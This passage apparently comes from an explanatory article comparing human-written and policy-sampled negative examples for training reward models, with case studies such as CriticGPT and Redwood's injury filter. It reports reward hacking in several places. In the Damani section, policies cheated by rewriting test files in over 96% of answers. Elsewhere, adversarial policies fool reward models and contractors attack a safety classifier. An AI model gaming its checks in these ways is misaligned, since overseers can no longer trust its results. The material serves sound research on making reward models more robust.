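| Goyal and Durrett, XSum summaries | Mostly policy-sampled, constructed | Accuracy at detecting errors | Mostly policy-sampled |

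Constructed negatives are the closest substitute for human-written ones in these comparisons, but results from them may understate how well human-written negatives can work. The program that edited Li and colleagues' captions could not learn from the policy's mistakes, whereas a person who had read some of the policy's captions could write similar errors into new ones.

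## When have human-written negatives worked as well or better?

The best evidence for using errors written by people comes from CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code. Critics trained only on ChatGPT's unedited answers did much worse than those that also learned from bugs that contractors inserted. But the study didn't use the critics to train a better coding policy. Other researchers have used people's errors to strengthen a filter, and people's ordinary writing to train reward models. Only one of these projects used the result to train a policy, and its negatives were passages of web text attached to the wrong opening.

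### Inserted bugs and CriticGPT

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's code, because a rater who overlooks a bug may reward the answer that contains it. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert bugs that an existing critic missed at least once. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, for the research team as well as for critics. They twice gave the contractors a newer critic to test against, so many of the bugs were chosen to get past ChatGPT and many to get past an early CriticGPT.

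Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the code they had altered, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own bug descriptions. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it. To review new code, the system generated 28 critiques and picked one by its reward model score plus a bonus for each passage the critique commented on.

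Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of ChatGPT's natural mistakes to contractors' critiques 63% of the time, although the contractors had spent a median of about 50 minutes on each. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's at the same rate. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching CriticGPT's detection rate on inserted bugs with a larger model alone would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute.

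These figures show that the critic was good, but not that training on inserted bugs made it good. To test that, the researchers trained other critics only on critiques of unedited answers. These critics were much worse at finding inserted bugs, as expected, but also at finding ChatGPT's natural ones. The paper gives no numbers for this comparison, and GPT-4, not human raters, did the judging.

McAleese and colleagues suspect the difference came from the labels. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was an ordinary low-rated answer from ChatGPT, but agreed more often when it contained a bug that had been inserted and described. In the /safedir task, a contractor who has replaced `realpath` with `abspath` knows that the function no longer follows links, so they can tell that a critique mentioning links is right. A rater who receives ChatGPT's `startswith`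 check has to find the flaw before judging whether a critique has found it.

If this explanation is correct, the advantage came from knowing where the bug was, and natural bugs can be described too, as they are in the Human Detected Bugs test set. A fairer comparison would train one critic on natural bugs that reviewers had already described and another on the same number of inserted bugs. The unedited answers also differed in that many contained no serious bug. The experiment therefore supports training on known errors, but it doesn't show whether critics learn more from people's errors than from the policy's.

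The inserted bugs also weren't negatives for CriticGPT's own reward model. That model scored critiques, and it learned mainly from human-labeled critiques written by models, including successive versions of the critic. The contractors put their bugs in the code under review, so the critic learned to judge code that had known errors to check its critiques against.

Because its training relied on inserted bugs, CriticGPT learned during reinforcement learning to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely inserted. Without the search step, its critiques of ChatGPT's natural mistakes could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's own critiques. McAleese and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to greater caution, since the critic also made fewer false claims, and partly to a smaller training budget. The search step made the critiques more comprehensive again. Still, the regret bound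 would lead one to expect this weakness.

The critic's training carried over to some natural errors outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't about programming. Contractors confirmed a serious problem in 24% of the answers it flagged. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The gap somewhat overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only flagged answers.

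It is unknown whether any of this would improve a coding policy. McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal test would train policies with and without the critic's help for raters, but they found this too expensive. In a smaller test on competition problems, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two model-written programs was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave no significant help. The researchers had sampled many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, and they suspect that a single critique could not make up for so much sampling. A policy under strong optimisation would also produce many attempts, so such a critic might fail to help raters in training too.

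### People attacking a filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked people to write examples that would fool a filter on a policy's outputs. The policy was a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The filter, a 304-million-parameter classifier, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. It is a reward model in the broad sense used here, with a cut-off score that determines which continuations get through.

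The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled continuations written by the policy, so its negatives were policy-sampled. Contractors then wrote stories with injuries that the classifier accepted as safe. GPT-3 paraphrased many of these, which produced constructed negatives. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier with all the attacks so far in place of an equal number of the original examples.

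The attacks made the classifier harder to fool. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Training on the earlier attacks also helped against the tool-assisted ones, so what the classifier learned generalized beyond the attacks it was trained on. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant, according to a researcher who blindly rated ten per classifier. One continuation that fooled the first classifier revealed that a character had only one hand, while the worst example in the last classifier's sample only implied that a character's father had died earlier.

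However, the attacks made no measurable difference on the policy's own continuations. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new continuations, and 2,447 of them contained an injury.

| Training data | Attack examples added | Injuries missed | Safe continuations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's continuations only | None | 2 | 25.5% |
| Plus attacks written without the tool | 1,492 | 3 | 27.0% |
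| Plus GPT-3's paraphrases | 12,514 | 2 | 27.8% |
| Plus attacks written with the tool | 4,904 | 2 | 24.5% |

The first classifier left almost no room for improvement. The researchers had set a very strict cut-off, which rejected about a quarter of the safe continuations, and readers still found the filtered text about as good as the unfiltered text. With two or three misses per classifier, the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the failure rate. But replacing about 11% of the original training data with attacks didn't visibly make the classifier worse at judging the policy.

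Ziegler and colleagues never trained the policy against the filter. If they had, the policy might have drifted towards injuries that the filter overlooked, and the filter's resistance to human attacks might then have mattered. Or the policy might have exposed failures of another kind. The contractors tended to write borderline cases, especially against the later classifiers, while the researchers used different approaches and found more blatant failures. More hours from the same contractors might therefore have added little.

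### Text that people have already written

Deliberate errors take time to write, but the internet already contains a huge amount of text that readers have ranked or rejected. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used such text for an extra stage of reward model training before the main one. Their pairs came from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted as suspected vandalism. Vandalism is close to an inserted error because someone has spoiled an existing text, while a less popular forum answer may just be less useful.

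The extra stage used millions of pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on much smaller datasets about summaries, everyday events and ethical judgements. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly raised accuracy for models above roughly a billion parameters, and with 5,000 pairs the benefit was smaller. Forum posts helped with tasks very different from forum discussions, but the researchers measured accuracy on held-out examples, not the quality of a policy trained on the reward models' scores.

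Labeling one answer in each pair good and the other bad worked better than teaching the model the full ranking. Askell and colleagues suspect that a detailed ranking is hard to undo in fine-tuning, whereas good-or-bad labels teach useful features without fixing strong preferences. Even training the model to tell human text from model text worked well as preparation for fine-tuning. In a finished reward model, relying on that distinction would be a source shortcut, but here later training could redirect it. This suggests using human-written negatives first and the policy's errors last.

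In their tests on code, the same researchers compared correct programs with incorrect ones, all written by models. They excluded the original human programs so that the reward model couldn't learn to use authorship as a sign of correctness.

Creative writing has no tests to run, which makes readers' votes more attractive as labels. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum for fiction written from prompts. The worse story in each pair is a human-written negative only in the weak sense that readers liked it less, and even it had at least 10 upvotes. Grammatical mistakes didn't generally set these stories apart, and they were more often dry or confusing.

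Fein and colleagues' best reward model agreed with readers' votes on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tested without such training. But the test pairs came from the same forum as the training pairs. To test whether the reward model could also judge AI-written stories, they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. They then showed crowdworkers the stories the reward model ranked best and worst. The crowdworkers preferred the best one 57% of the time and the worst one 41% of the time, while Claude's choices did no better than chance.

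So a reward model trained on people's stories could judge models' stories, though not very well. Best-of-n depends on telling the first-ranked story from a typical one, which should be harder than telling the first from the last of 64. Individual readers' judgments vary more than vote totals, which may explain part of the drop from 78%. Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy, nor did they train a reward model on pairs of GPT stories for comparison. Developers may still find the data useful in a mixture. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method that trains reward models with human critiques, includes LitBench's training pairs in its data.

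The only project that trained a policy took its negatives from ordinary web pages. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split passages of mathematical web text into an opening and a continuation. The real continuation was the positive, and continuations of other passages in the same training batch were the negatives. People presumably wrote most of the text, but a program constructed the negatives by pairing openings with the wrong continuations, so they weren't errors that people had made.

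Li and colleagues' density-ratio argument implies that such pairs should mainly teach a reward model whether a continuation fits its opening, which is easy to judge when the passages concern different topics. Fan and colleagues improved accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 7.7 points when they allowed cuts in the middle of a sentence, compared with 0.8 points when they kept sentences whole. They explain that keeping sentences whole forced them to discard many passages, which left batches of unrelated text. With cuts allowed anywhere, many negatives came from the same page as the positive, so the model had to learn finer differences.

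The researchers then used a reward model of this kind, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, to train two Llama policies by reinforcement learning. They compared it with the same Qwen model before reward training and with two Skywork reward models, which had been trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH, which contains competition problems, and on GSM8K, the school arithmetic set introduced by Cobbe and colleagues.

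| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen network without reward training | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

Both policies improved, but little of the improvement came from training the reward model on web text. The smaller policy gained 15.2 points on MATH, compared with 13.1 when the reward model was untrained. Across the four tests, training on web text added between 0.7 and 2.1 points. Fan and colleagues take this consistent advantage as evidence that the reward model learned something useful, which is reasonable, although the published scores have no margins of error. They didn't train a reward model on the policies'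 own wrong solutions, so we can't tell from this experiment which source is better.

Their best-of-n tests also show how fragile such a reward model can be. With the main version, which penalised extreme scores, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then levelled off as the number of samples grew. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked after a few samples and eventually fell below that of a random choice, even though the reward model's benchmark score had improved by 6.4 points.

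### Conditions that favour people's errors

Human-written errors are most attractive when raters can't reliably recognise the policy's errors, because a contractor who inserts a bug also supplies its label. This advantage mostly disappears when tests can check every program, as in CodeScaler, because the tests label the policy's failures about as reliably. Writers' judgments of their own work aren't always reliable either. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually overrated their own critiques, and Ziegler and colleagues had two other contractors check each attack in their final evaluation. Labels based on votes need similar care. When Fein and colleagues tried a set of 395,000 story pairs without controlling for when each story appeared, accuracy levelled off at 65%, below what the much smaller curated set achieved.

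Writing negatives deliberately also has an advantage when failures are rare and serious. Redwood's first classifier missed two injuries in 100,033 continuations, or about one in 50,000, so random sampling would yield very few of the negatives most useful for training it. A contractor with the tool could write one in 13 minutes. The written negatives aren't quite equivalent to sampled ones, because contractors could alter the story as well as its last sentence, and the policy might never be given such a story. But when a failure must not happen even once, a developer may prefer a somewhat artificial example to none.

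Such failures may not stay rare. Suppose that an error makes up one in 50,000 of the policy's outputs and the reward model scores it 2 points above everything else. By the formula for the optimal policy, reinforcement learning with β = 0.2 would raise its share to about 31%. A person can write the error before training makes it common. Much like an optimised policy, the attackers at Redwood searched for bad outputs that received good scores. But they wrote only a few thousand, in readable English, and a policy can produce far more variations, including some that nobody would think to write. An attack set therefore works better alongside the policy's own errors than in place of them. At Redwood, the policy's continuations made up about 89% of the last classifier's training data.

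Finally, inserted errors work best when the error is the only sign of the edit. CriticGPT's contractors changed a few details of ChatGPT's code, so both the good and bad versions kept ChatGPT's style. To check for accidental clues, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly and performance improved steadily with size, which suggests that there were no obvious clues. A larger model might still have used faint traces of editing as well as the bugs. LitBench avoids such clues in another way, because people wrote both stories in each pair. If a contractor wrote the whole bad program and ChatGPT wrote the good one, differences in style could reveal which was bad, however carefully the contractor chose the bug.

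## How are policy failures collected and labelled, and what goes wrong?

The policy's own mistakes are scattered among its good answers, so someone has to find them, whereas a contractor who inserts a bug already knows where it is. Finding them takes time, so developers have looked for ways to shorten the search or do it without people. Each of these shortcuts can put wrong labels into the training data.

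### The basic loop

The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the current policy, labels each one right or wrong, and pairs right answers with wrong answers to the same prompt. The reward model trains on these pairs. The policy then trains against the new reward model, and the next round starts with fresh samples.

Suppose ChatGPT answers the /safedir task eight times, and tests show that five functions are safe and three aren't. Pairing each safe function with each unsafe one gives 15 pairs, but they contain only three unsafe functions, which could all rely on the same `startswith` check. A prompt gives no pairs if the policy gets every answer right or every answer wrong. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, sampling four answers per prompt produces a usable pair for 19% of prompts, and sampling 16 does so for 56%. These shares are lower when failures cluster on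 a few hard prompts.

Li and colleagues went through this loop only once, and 2,000 prompts were enough for their 3,462 policy-sampled pairs.

### What a sampled failure costs

Where no automatic check exists, people have to read the policy's answers to find the wrong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer takes 10 minutes to judge an answer and a programmer takes 40 minutes to write a convincing wrong one. If 5% of the policy's answers are wrong, the reviewer reads 20 answers on average to find one failure, which takes 200 minutes, five times as long as writing one.

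Getting one negative by sampling from the policy takes, on average, the time to label one sample divided by the policy's failure rate. Writing one by hand takes equally long when the failure rate equals the labelling time divided by the writing time, which is 25% here.

| Policy's failure rate | Reviewing time per failure found | Right answers found along the way | Time to write an error |
|---|---|---|---|
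| 1% | 1,000 minutes | 99 | 40 minutes |
| 5% | 200 minutes | 19 | 40 minutes |
| 25% | 40 minutes | 3 | 40 minutes |
| 50% | 20 minutes | 1 | 40 minutes |

This comparison undervalues sampling, because the reviewer also identifies right answers. A developer who pays for written errors still needs right answers to pair with them. If each written error needs one checked right answer, the break-even failure rate falls to about 19%. Additional right answers are probably less useful. In the coding experiments by Shum and colleagues, two successes for every failure generally worked best, so most of the 19 right answers in the second row might add little.

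Sampled failures also cost more to collect as the policy improves. If the failure rate falls from 25% to 1%, each new failure takes 25 times as long to find. Writing errors then becomes cheaper by comparison, but the remaining failures may also be the hardest for a writer to guess. When automatic tests do the labelling, it takes almost no human time, so sampling is cheaper than writing errors at nearly any failure rate.

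If reviewers miss half of the failures, the reviewing time per failure found doubles to 400 minutes at a 5% failure rate. The missed failures enter the training data as positives and make up about one in 39 of the positive examples.

### Choosing which answers to label

Reviewers find more errors in the same time if they read mainly answers that are likely to be wrong. Lightman and colleagues needed people to label the steps of mathematical solutions, but a program could check the final answers. They showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best current reward model. In the cost example, this raises the failure rate among the answers that people read to nearly 100%. The high scores matter too, because training on a wrong answer that already scores low would hardly change the reward model.

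A controlled test with human labellers was too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used a large reward model to label solutions instead. They trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the wrong ones that the small model scored highest. The other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong. They estimate that this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

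The benefit appeared to shrink for the largest training set, which used 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem. Lightman and colleagues suspect that these solutions lacked variety because so many were selected from a limited pool. The human time needed could also fall by less than a factor of 2.6, because people may take longer to find the mistake in a convincing solution.

When the researchers repeated the selection, retraining the small reward model on the labels collected so far, training became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. The policy stayed the same throughout, so this doesn't contradict the evidence for refreshing a reward model when the policy changes, but it shows that an extra round isn't always worth the effort.

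### Searching for overrated answers

Selection can only find errors that the policy already makes often enough to sample. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to look for answers that a reward model overrates. This adversarial policy starts from the same model as the ordinary one, but its reward depends on a disagreement between two reward models:

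`adversarial reward = target model's score - λ * second model's score`

The weight λ is usually above 1, so the adversarial policy gains most from answers that the second model scores very low. It earns this reward only if the target model scores the answer above the ordinary policy's average, and otherwise receives a penalty. The researchers keep the answers on which the two models disagree far more than usual and pair each with an above-average answer from the ordinary policy, which doesn't require anyone to read the answers.

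The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the overrated answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 of the new pairs to the original training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack stopped working. Policies could then train for three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model before they began to exploit the reward.

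An ordinary policy would have found few of these errors. Bukharin and colleagues compared an ordinary policy with the adversarial one in a simulation where a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. They trained the ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and it fooled the target model on 8% of new prompts. The adversarial policy, with four attempts per prompt, fooled it on all of them. The adversarial policy's answers are, strictly speaking, other-model negatives, but they may resemble what an ordinary policy would produce under much stronger optimisation.

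The method treats disagreement between the two reward models as a sign that an answer is bad, which is reasonable only for unusual answers. In the simulation, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward on the ordinary policy's answers (-0.05), but a strong negative correlation on the adversarial policy's answers (-0.70). An error that both reward models overrate produces little disagreement, so the search is likely to miss it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) takes a related approach, using rewards to guide an adversarial search for failures.

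### When the reward model learns who wrote the answer

In the pairs that Bukharin and colleagues added, the ordinary policy generated all the good answers and the adversarial policy generated all the bad ones. A reward model could learn to detect which policy generated an answer instead of judging its quality. This shortcut may do little harm when the bad answers contain random text, but it can ruin a reward model when people write the good answers and the policy generates the bad ones.

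This source shortcut explains why the reward model that Li and colleagues trained on such pairs scored 36%. Models had written both answers to every question in the benchmark. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward model had learned to recognise and prefer human writing, and that this preference happened to favour the wrong answer when neither was written by a person.

The shortcut also made the reward model worse than random at choosing captions. When it picked one of the policy's 16 captions, the chosen caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the image 42% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. It did worse in all four tests, although by only one or two points in two of them.

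The basic loop reduces this risk by taking both answers from the same policy, so the policy's probability of writing each answer cancels out of the density formula. The reward model may still learn other shortcuts, such as penalising length if the policy's wrong answers are usually longer than its right ones.

A developer can test for a source shortcut with two test sets. One pairs the policy's right answers with people's wrong ones, and the other pairs people's right answers with the policy's wrong ones. A reward model that judges answers by who wrote them will do well on one set and badly on the other.

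### Rewarding human likeness on purpose

Recognising human authorship can be useful if a separate check ensures that the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model called a discriminator to estimate the probability that a person wrote an answer. They kept retraining it on the policy's latest outputs and combined it with an automatic check:

`reward = (1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0) * probability of human authorship`

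With equal numbers of human and policy answers, an ideal discriminator's log odds are the log of the ratio of human density to policy density. A source shortcut adds this same quantity to a reward model's score. Here it can't raise the reward for a wrong answer as long as the check works, because an answer that fails the check gets zero reward. The discriminator can learn to recognise policy outputs that contain no errors, as long as they differ from what people write.

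In one experiment, the policy had to repair faulty programs. Training on test results alone taught it to rewrite whole functions, while people usually changed only a few lines. Combining test results with the discriminator's score raised its success rate from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as people's. Training on the discriminator alone produced small edits but didn't improve the success rate. The discriminator had evidently learned what human repairs look like but not which ones work, so the reward still needed to include a correctness check.

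The combined reward also helped when the check itself was faulty. Damani and colleagues used arithmetic puzzles in which the policy could cheat by rewriting the test file. Policies trained first to imitate demonstrations and then on the test results cheated in over 96% of their answers. With the combined reward, the rate was 1%. Cheating increased briefly after about 30 training steps, then almost disappeared. The researchers think the discriminator began to detect it once it became common.

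The demonstrations for these puzzles, however, came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than from people, and a tenth of them also cheated. The result therefore supports rewarding resemblance to mostly good examples, whoever wrote them. Adding the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them performed much worse on the puzzles, because a cheating answer still earned credit for passing the tests.

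Discriminators are also prone to shortcuts. When Damani and colleagues trained one on complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. They got better results by giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

### Errors that labellers miss

Taking both answers from the same policy doesn't help if the labels are wrong. An ideal verifier trained with the cross-entropy loss predicts how likely the labeller is to accept an answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of safe functions in the /safedir task and reject the rest because they look unfamiliar. Suppose they also accept 97% of functions that call `realpath` but then check only whether the result starts with "/safedir". The verifier would rank the faulty functions above the safe ones, even if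 it were trained on more labels from the same reviewers.

Automatic checks can also mislabel solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on identical solutions with two sets of right-or-wrong labels, one from checking the final answer and the other from their large reward model. The reward models trained on the large model's labels were noticeably better at choosing solutions. The researchers explain that the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which the answer check would accept.

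They also compared labels for whole solutions with labels for each step, again using the large reward model as the labeller. Step labels worked much better for every amount of data. People who label steps can stop at the first mistake. Without an answer key, they have to find a mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong, so marking where it is takes little extra work.

Labellers also do better when they know there is an error to find. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the correct final answer, so any solution that reached a different one had to contain a mistake. CriticGPT's contractors agreed more often about critiques when they already knew of a bug. Reviewers of open-ended answers have no such help, and an answer that misleads a reward model may well mislead them too.

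Mathematical proofs pose this problem because the final statement may be true even when the argument for it fails. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a verifier and a proof-writing policy in turn. The verifier identifies faults in proofs, so it is also a critic. It helps to train the policy, and the improved policy then writes proofs that are harder to check. The developers use more computation to verify these proofs and turn the results into new training labels, without human annotation.

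A verifier can also report faults that don't exist. A second check, which the developers call meta-verification, greatly reduced these false reports. The finished system's strong results on competition mathematics reflect all of its training, so they don't measure how accurate the automatic labels were. Checking a proof many times should remove occasional slips, but it won't reveal an error that the verifier misses every time.

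A developer who trains only on the policy's own failures can still use human-written errors to test its reviewers. It can mix answers with known inserted errors into the reviewers' work and measure how many they miss. The estimate will be too optimistic if the policy's errors are harder to notice than the inserted ones.

### Narrow coverage and forgetting

Even perfectly labelled failures cover only the prompts the developer sampled and the faults the check can detect. Li and colleagues' policy-sampled pairs covered only wrong answers to checkable questions and captions that mentioned objects not shown, so a reward model trained on them had little chance to learn about other faults.

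Training on new failures can also erase what the reward model learned before. Li and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on edited captions and trained it further on their 3,462 policy-sampled pairs. They trained another from scratch on those pairs alone. The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions, including results from their 4-billion-parameter experiment, which used only 2,400 policy-sampled pairs.

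| Training | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Edited captions only | 76.9% | 77.4% |
| Policy's failures only | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Edited captions, then the policy's failures | 68.9% | 76.2% |

After further training, the smaller model lost its eight-point advantage over a model that had never seen an edited caption. The larger model kept nearly all of its advantage. Li and colleagues attribute this to its 2,400 pairs being too few for training to reach the best fit, rather than to the model's size.

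The explanation depends on their reward models being simple, with only one trainable layer. For an idealised version of that layer, the loss has a single minimum, which depends on the training data and not on where training starts. Enough training on the policy's failures would then leave the model with the same weights whatever it had learned earlier. A fully trainable network has no such guarantee. It may keep more of its earlier learning, but it can also forget.

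Forgetting matters because an old error can return. A policy may have stopped making a mistake only because the reward model penalised it. If the new reward model scores that mistake highly, optimisation can make it common again.

The simplest remedy is to train on old and new failures together. In each round, Bukharin and colleagues added the new pairs to all the data collected so far and trained a new reward model from scratch. Pooling the data worked best in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues. But a small batch of new failures may have little influence within a large old dataset. Developers can check for both this problem and forgetting by testing each new reward model on a separate test set from every round.

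### Reweighting old labels

Because repeated labelling is expensive, several groups have tried to adapt reward models without it. Ackermann and colleagues take the most cautious approach and reweight old human labels. They train the policy for a while, retrain the reward model with the new weights, and continue.

With a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, this method raised the share of summaries preferred to a reference from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. These preferences were measured with a larger reward model. The method needed no new labels or samples for the reward model.

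However, much of the gain came from another change. After each stage, the researchers also made the latest policy the reference policy for the KL penalty, which let the policy change more over the course of training. In a separate single-run test, ordinary training achieved 59.6%, updating the reference policy alone achieved 67.5%, and the full method achieved 71.7%. So about two thirds of the improvement in that test didn't require a new reward model.

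The weights were also very mild. Large weights make training noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001. A pair of answers that had become a million times more likely would then count at most 1.4% more than before. Such small adjustments seem unlikely to account for the remaining four points. Retraining the reward model or random variation between runs may have contributed.

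Reweighting also can't add an error that nobody sampled. If no function in the old data opens files in /safedir_old, reweighting won't teach the reward model to reject one that does.

### Letting the models label themselves

New answers from the policy would include such errors, but the answers need labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, based the labels on agreement among the policy's answers. They sampled 10 answers to each instruction and grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group contained a high enough share of the answers, they used its highest-scoring answer as the positive example and a random answer from outside the group as the negative.

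They added these pairs to the original preference data, retrained the reward model, and then retrained the policy. In simulated judgements on 805 instructions, the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% to 50.2%. For a version trained and judged with human preferences, the win rate rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. These gains are small, and chance could explain some of them.

Agreement among samples is a poor label when the policy repeats the same mistake. Li and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter policy on 500 difficult questions about images. Its most common answer was wrong for 32% of them, even though that answer accounted for 85% of the samples on average. A confidence threshold would probably let many of these mistakes into the training data as positives, and any correct but less common answers could then become negatives.

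*The Flip Side of RLHF* takes labels from the reward model's own scores. Its method, SAVE, adds to the reward model a small component that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. SAVE labels answers that score above this average as positive and those below it as negative. Early in training, it ignores answers close to the average, but it gradually relaxes this filter until it uses every answer.

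SAVE raised the average accuracy of a reward model on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. It also raised policy win rates from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, and from 30.2% to 33.9% on the harder Arena-Hard.

SAVE can confirm the reward model's mistakes because no outside evidence corrects the model's ranking. For the /safedir task, SAVE labels the `startswith` function a positive if the reward model scores it above average, and labels the safe function a negative if the reward model scores it below average.

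SAVE's loss offers limited protection against overrated answers. It favours equal scores among the positives, so if the predicted average is 0 and two answers score 1 and 3, training raises the lower score and reduces the higher one. This could keep a single overrated answer from gaining an extreme lead, which may be partly why SAVE improves policies. But training still treats the overrated answer as a good one.

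The theory behind SAVE shows that training the policy can also produce useful examples for the reward model, provided that the policy exposes the reward model's errors and the loss responds to them. But if the loss is based on the reward model's own labels and those labels are wrong, it may not change the reward model in the right direction.

Ackermann and colleagues found some evidence that self-labelling can backfire. They wrote their own version of Lang and colleagues' method and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with reweighting. The table gives win rates against reference answers, again judged by a larger reward model.

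| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 80.5% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Self-labelled policy answers | 57.1% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| Reweighted old labels | 73.6% | 89.6% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

Self-labelling did worse than ordinary training in three of the four comparisons. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points in the first column, the only one with several runs. The new version may have differed from the original method in some details, so these results raise doubts about its reliability but don't refute Lang and colleagues' results.

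Confidence filters and older human labels can limit the damage, and Lang and colleagues used both. Neither catches a mistake that the models make confidently and the old labels don't cover. To catch those mistakes, the developer needs people or tests to label some of the policy's newest answers. The most useful answers to check are those whose scores have risen most since the last round, because they include any error that the policy has just learned to exploit.

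## Does the answer depend on how the reward is used?

How quickly a batch of negative examples goes out of date depends on how much the reward model's scores change the policy. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting policy generates, so that policy's errors remain the relevant ones. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the errors that the reward model needs to detect change too.

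### Best-of-n and the starting policy's errors

Take an answer that scores higher than a share u of everything the policy writes. It wins a best-of-n selection only if the other n - 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n - 1). It could be any of the n samples, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n * u^(n - 1). Averaging the logarithm of this multiplier over the chosen answers gives the KL divergence from the starting policy:

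`KL = log n - (n - 1)/n`

This comes to 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 3.17 nats at n = 64, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. The derivation assumes that no two samples have the same score. When answers repeat or tie, the formula is only an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising. For instance, if the policy gives the top-scoring answer half the time, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer draws.

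The multiplier itself matters more for the choice of negatives. In best-of-n sampling it never exceeds n, so best-of-64 can make an error at most 64 times as common. The table shows how common an error can become in the worst case, when the reward model scores it above every other answer. The last column uses the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with β = 0.2 and an error that scores 2 points above everything else.

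| Error's share of the starting policy's outputs | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 | Best-of-1,000 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 47% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 63% | 96% |
| 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.13% | 2.0% | 31% |

A developer who labels a few thousand of the starting policy's answers will probably find some examples of an error that occurs in 0.1% of them, but will almost certainly miss one that occurs in 0.002%. Under best-of-64, missing the rarer error hardly matters unless a single failure is unacceptable, as it was for Redwood's injury filter. The labeled errors also stay useful as long as the policy and the prompts don't change.

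Best-of-n also tolerates some ranking errors, because it uses only the top-scoring answer. A reward model can put the 15 losing answers in any order without affecting the result. The most useful negatives are therefore errors that compete with the policy's best answers, like the high-scoring wrong solutions that Lightman and colleagues showed to their labellers.

All this assumes that the policy stays fixed. If the developer trains the policy on the selected answers and then repeats the selection, the changes accumulate much as they do in reinforcement learning.

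### Why reinforcement learning keeps finding new errors

In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the last update produced. An error whose odds double with every update goes from one in 50,000 outputs to more than half of them in 16 updates. Best-of-n selects only once, so increases in an error's odds don't compound.

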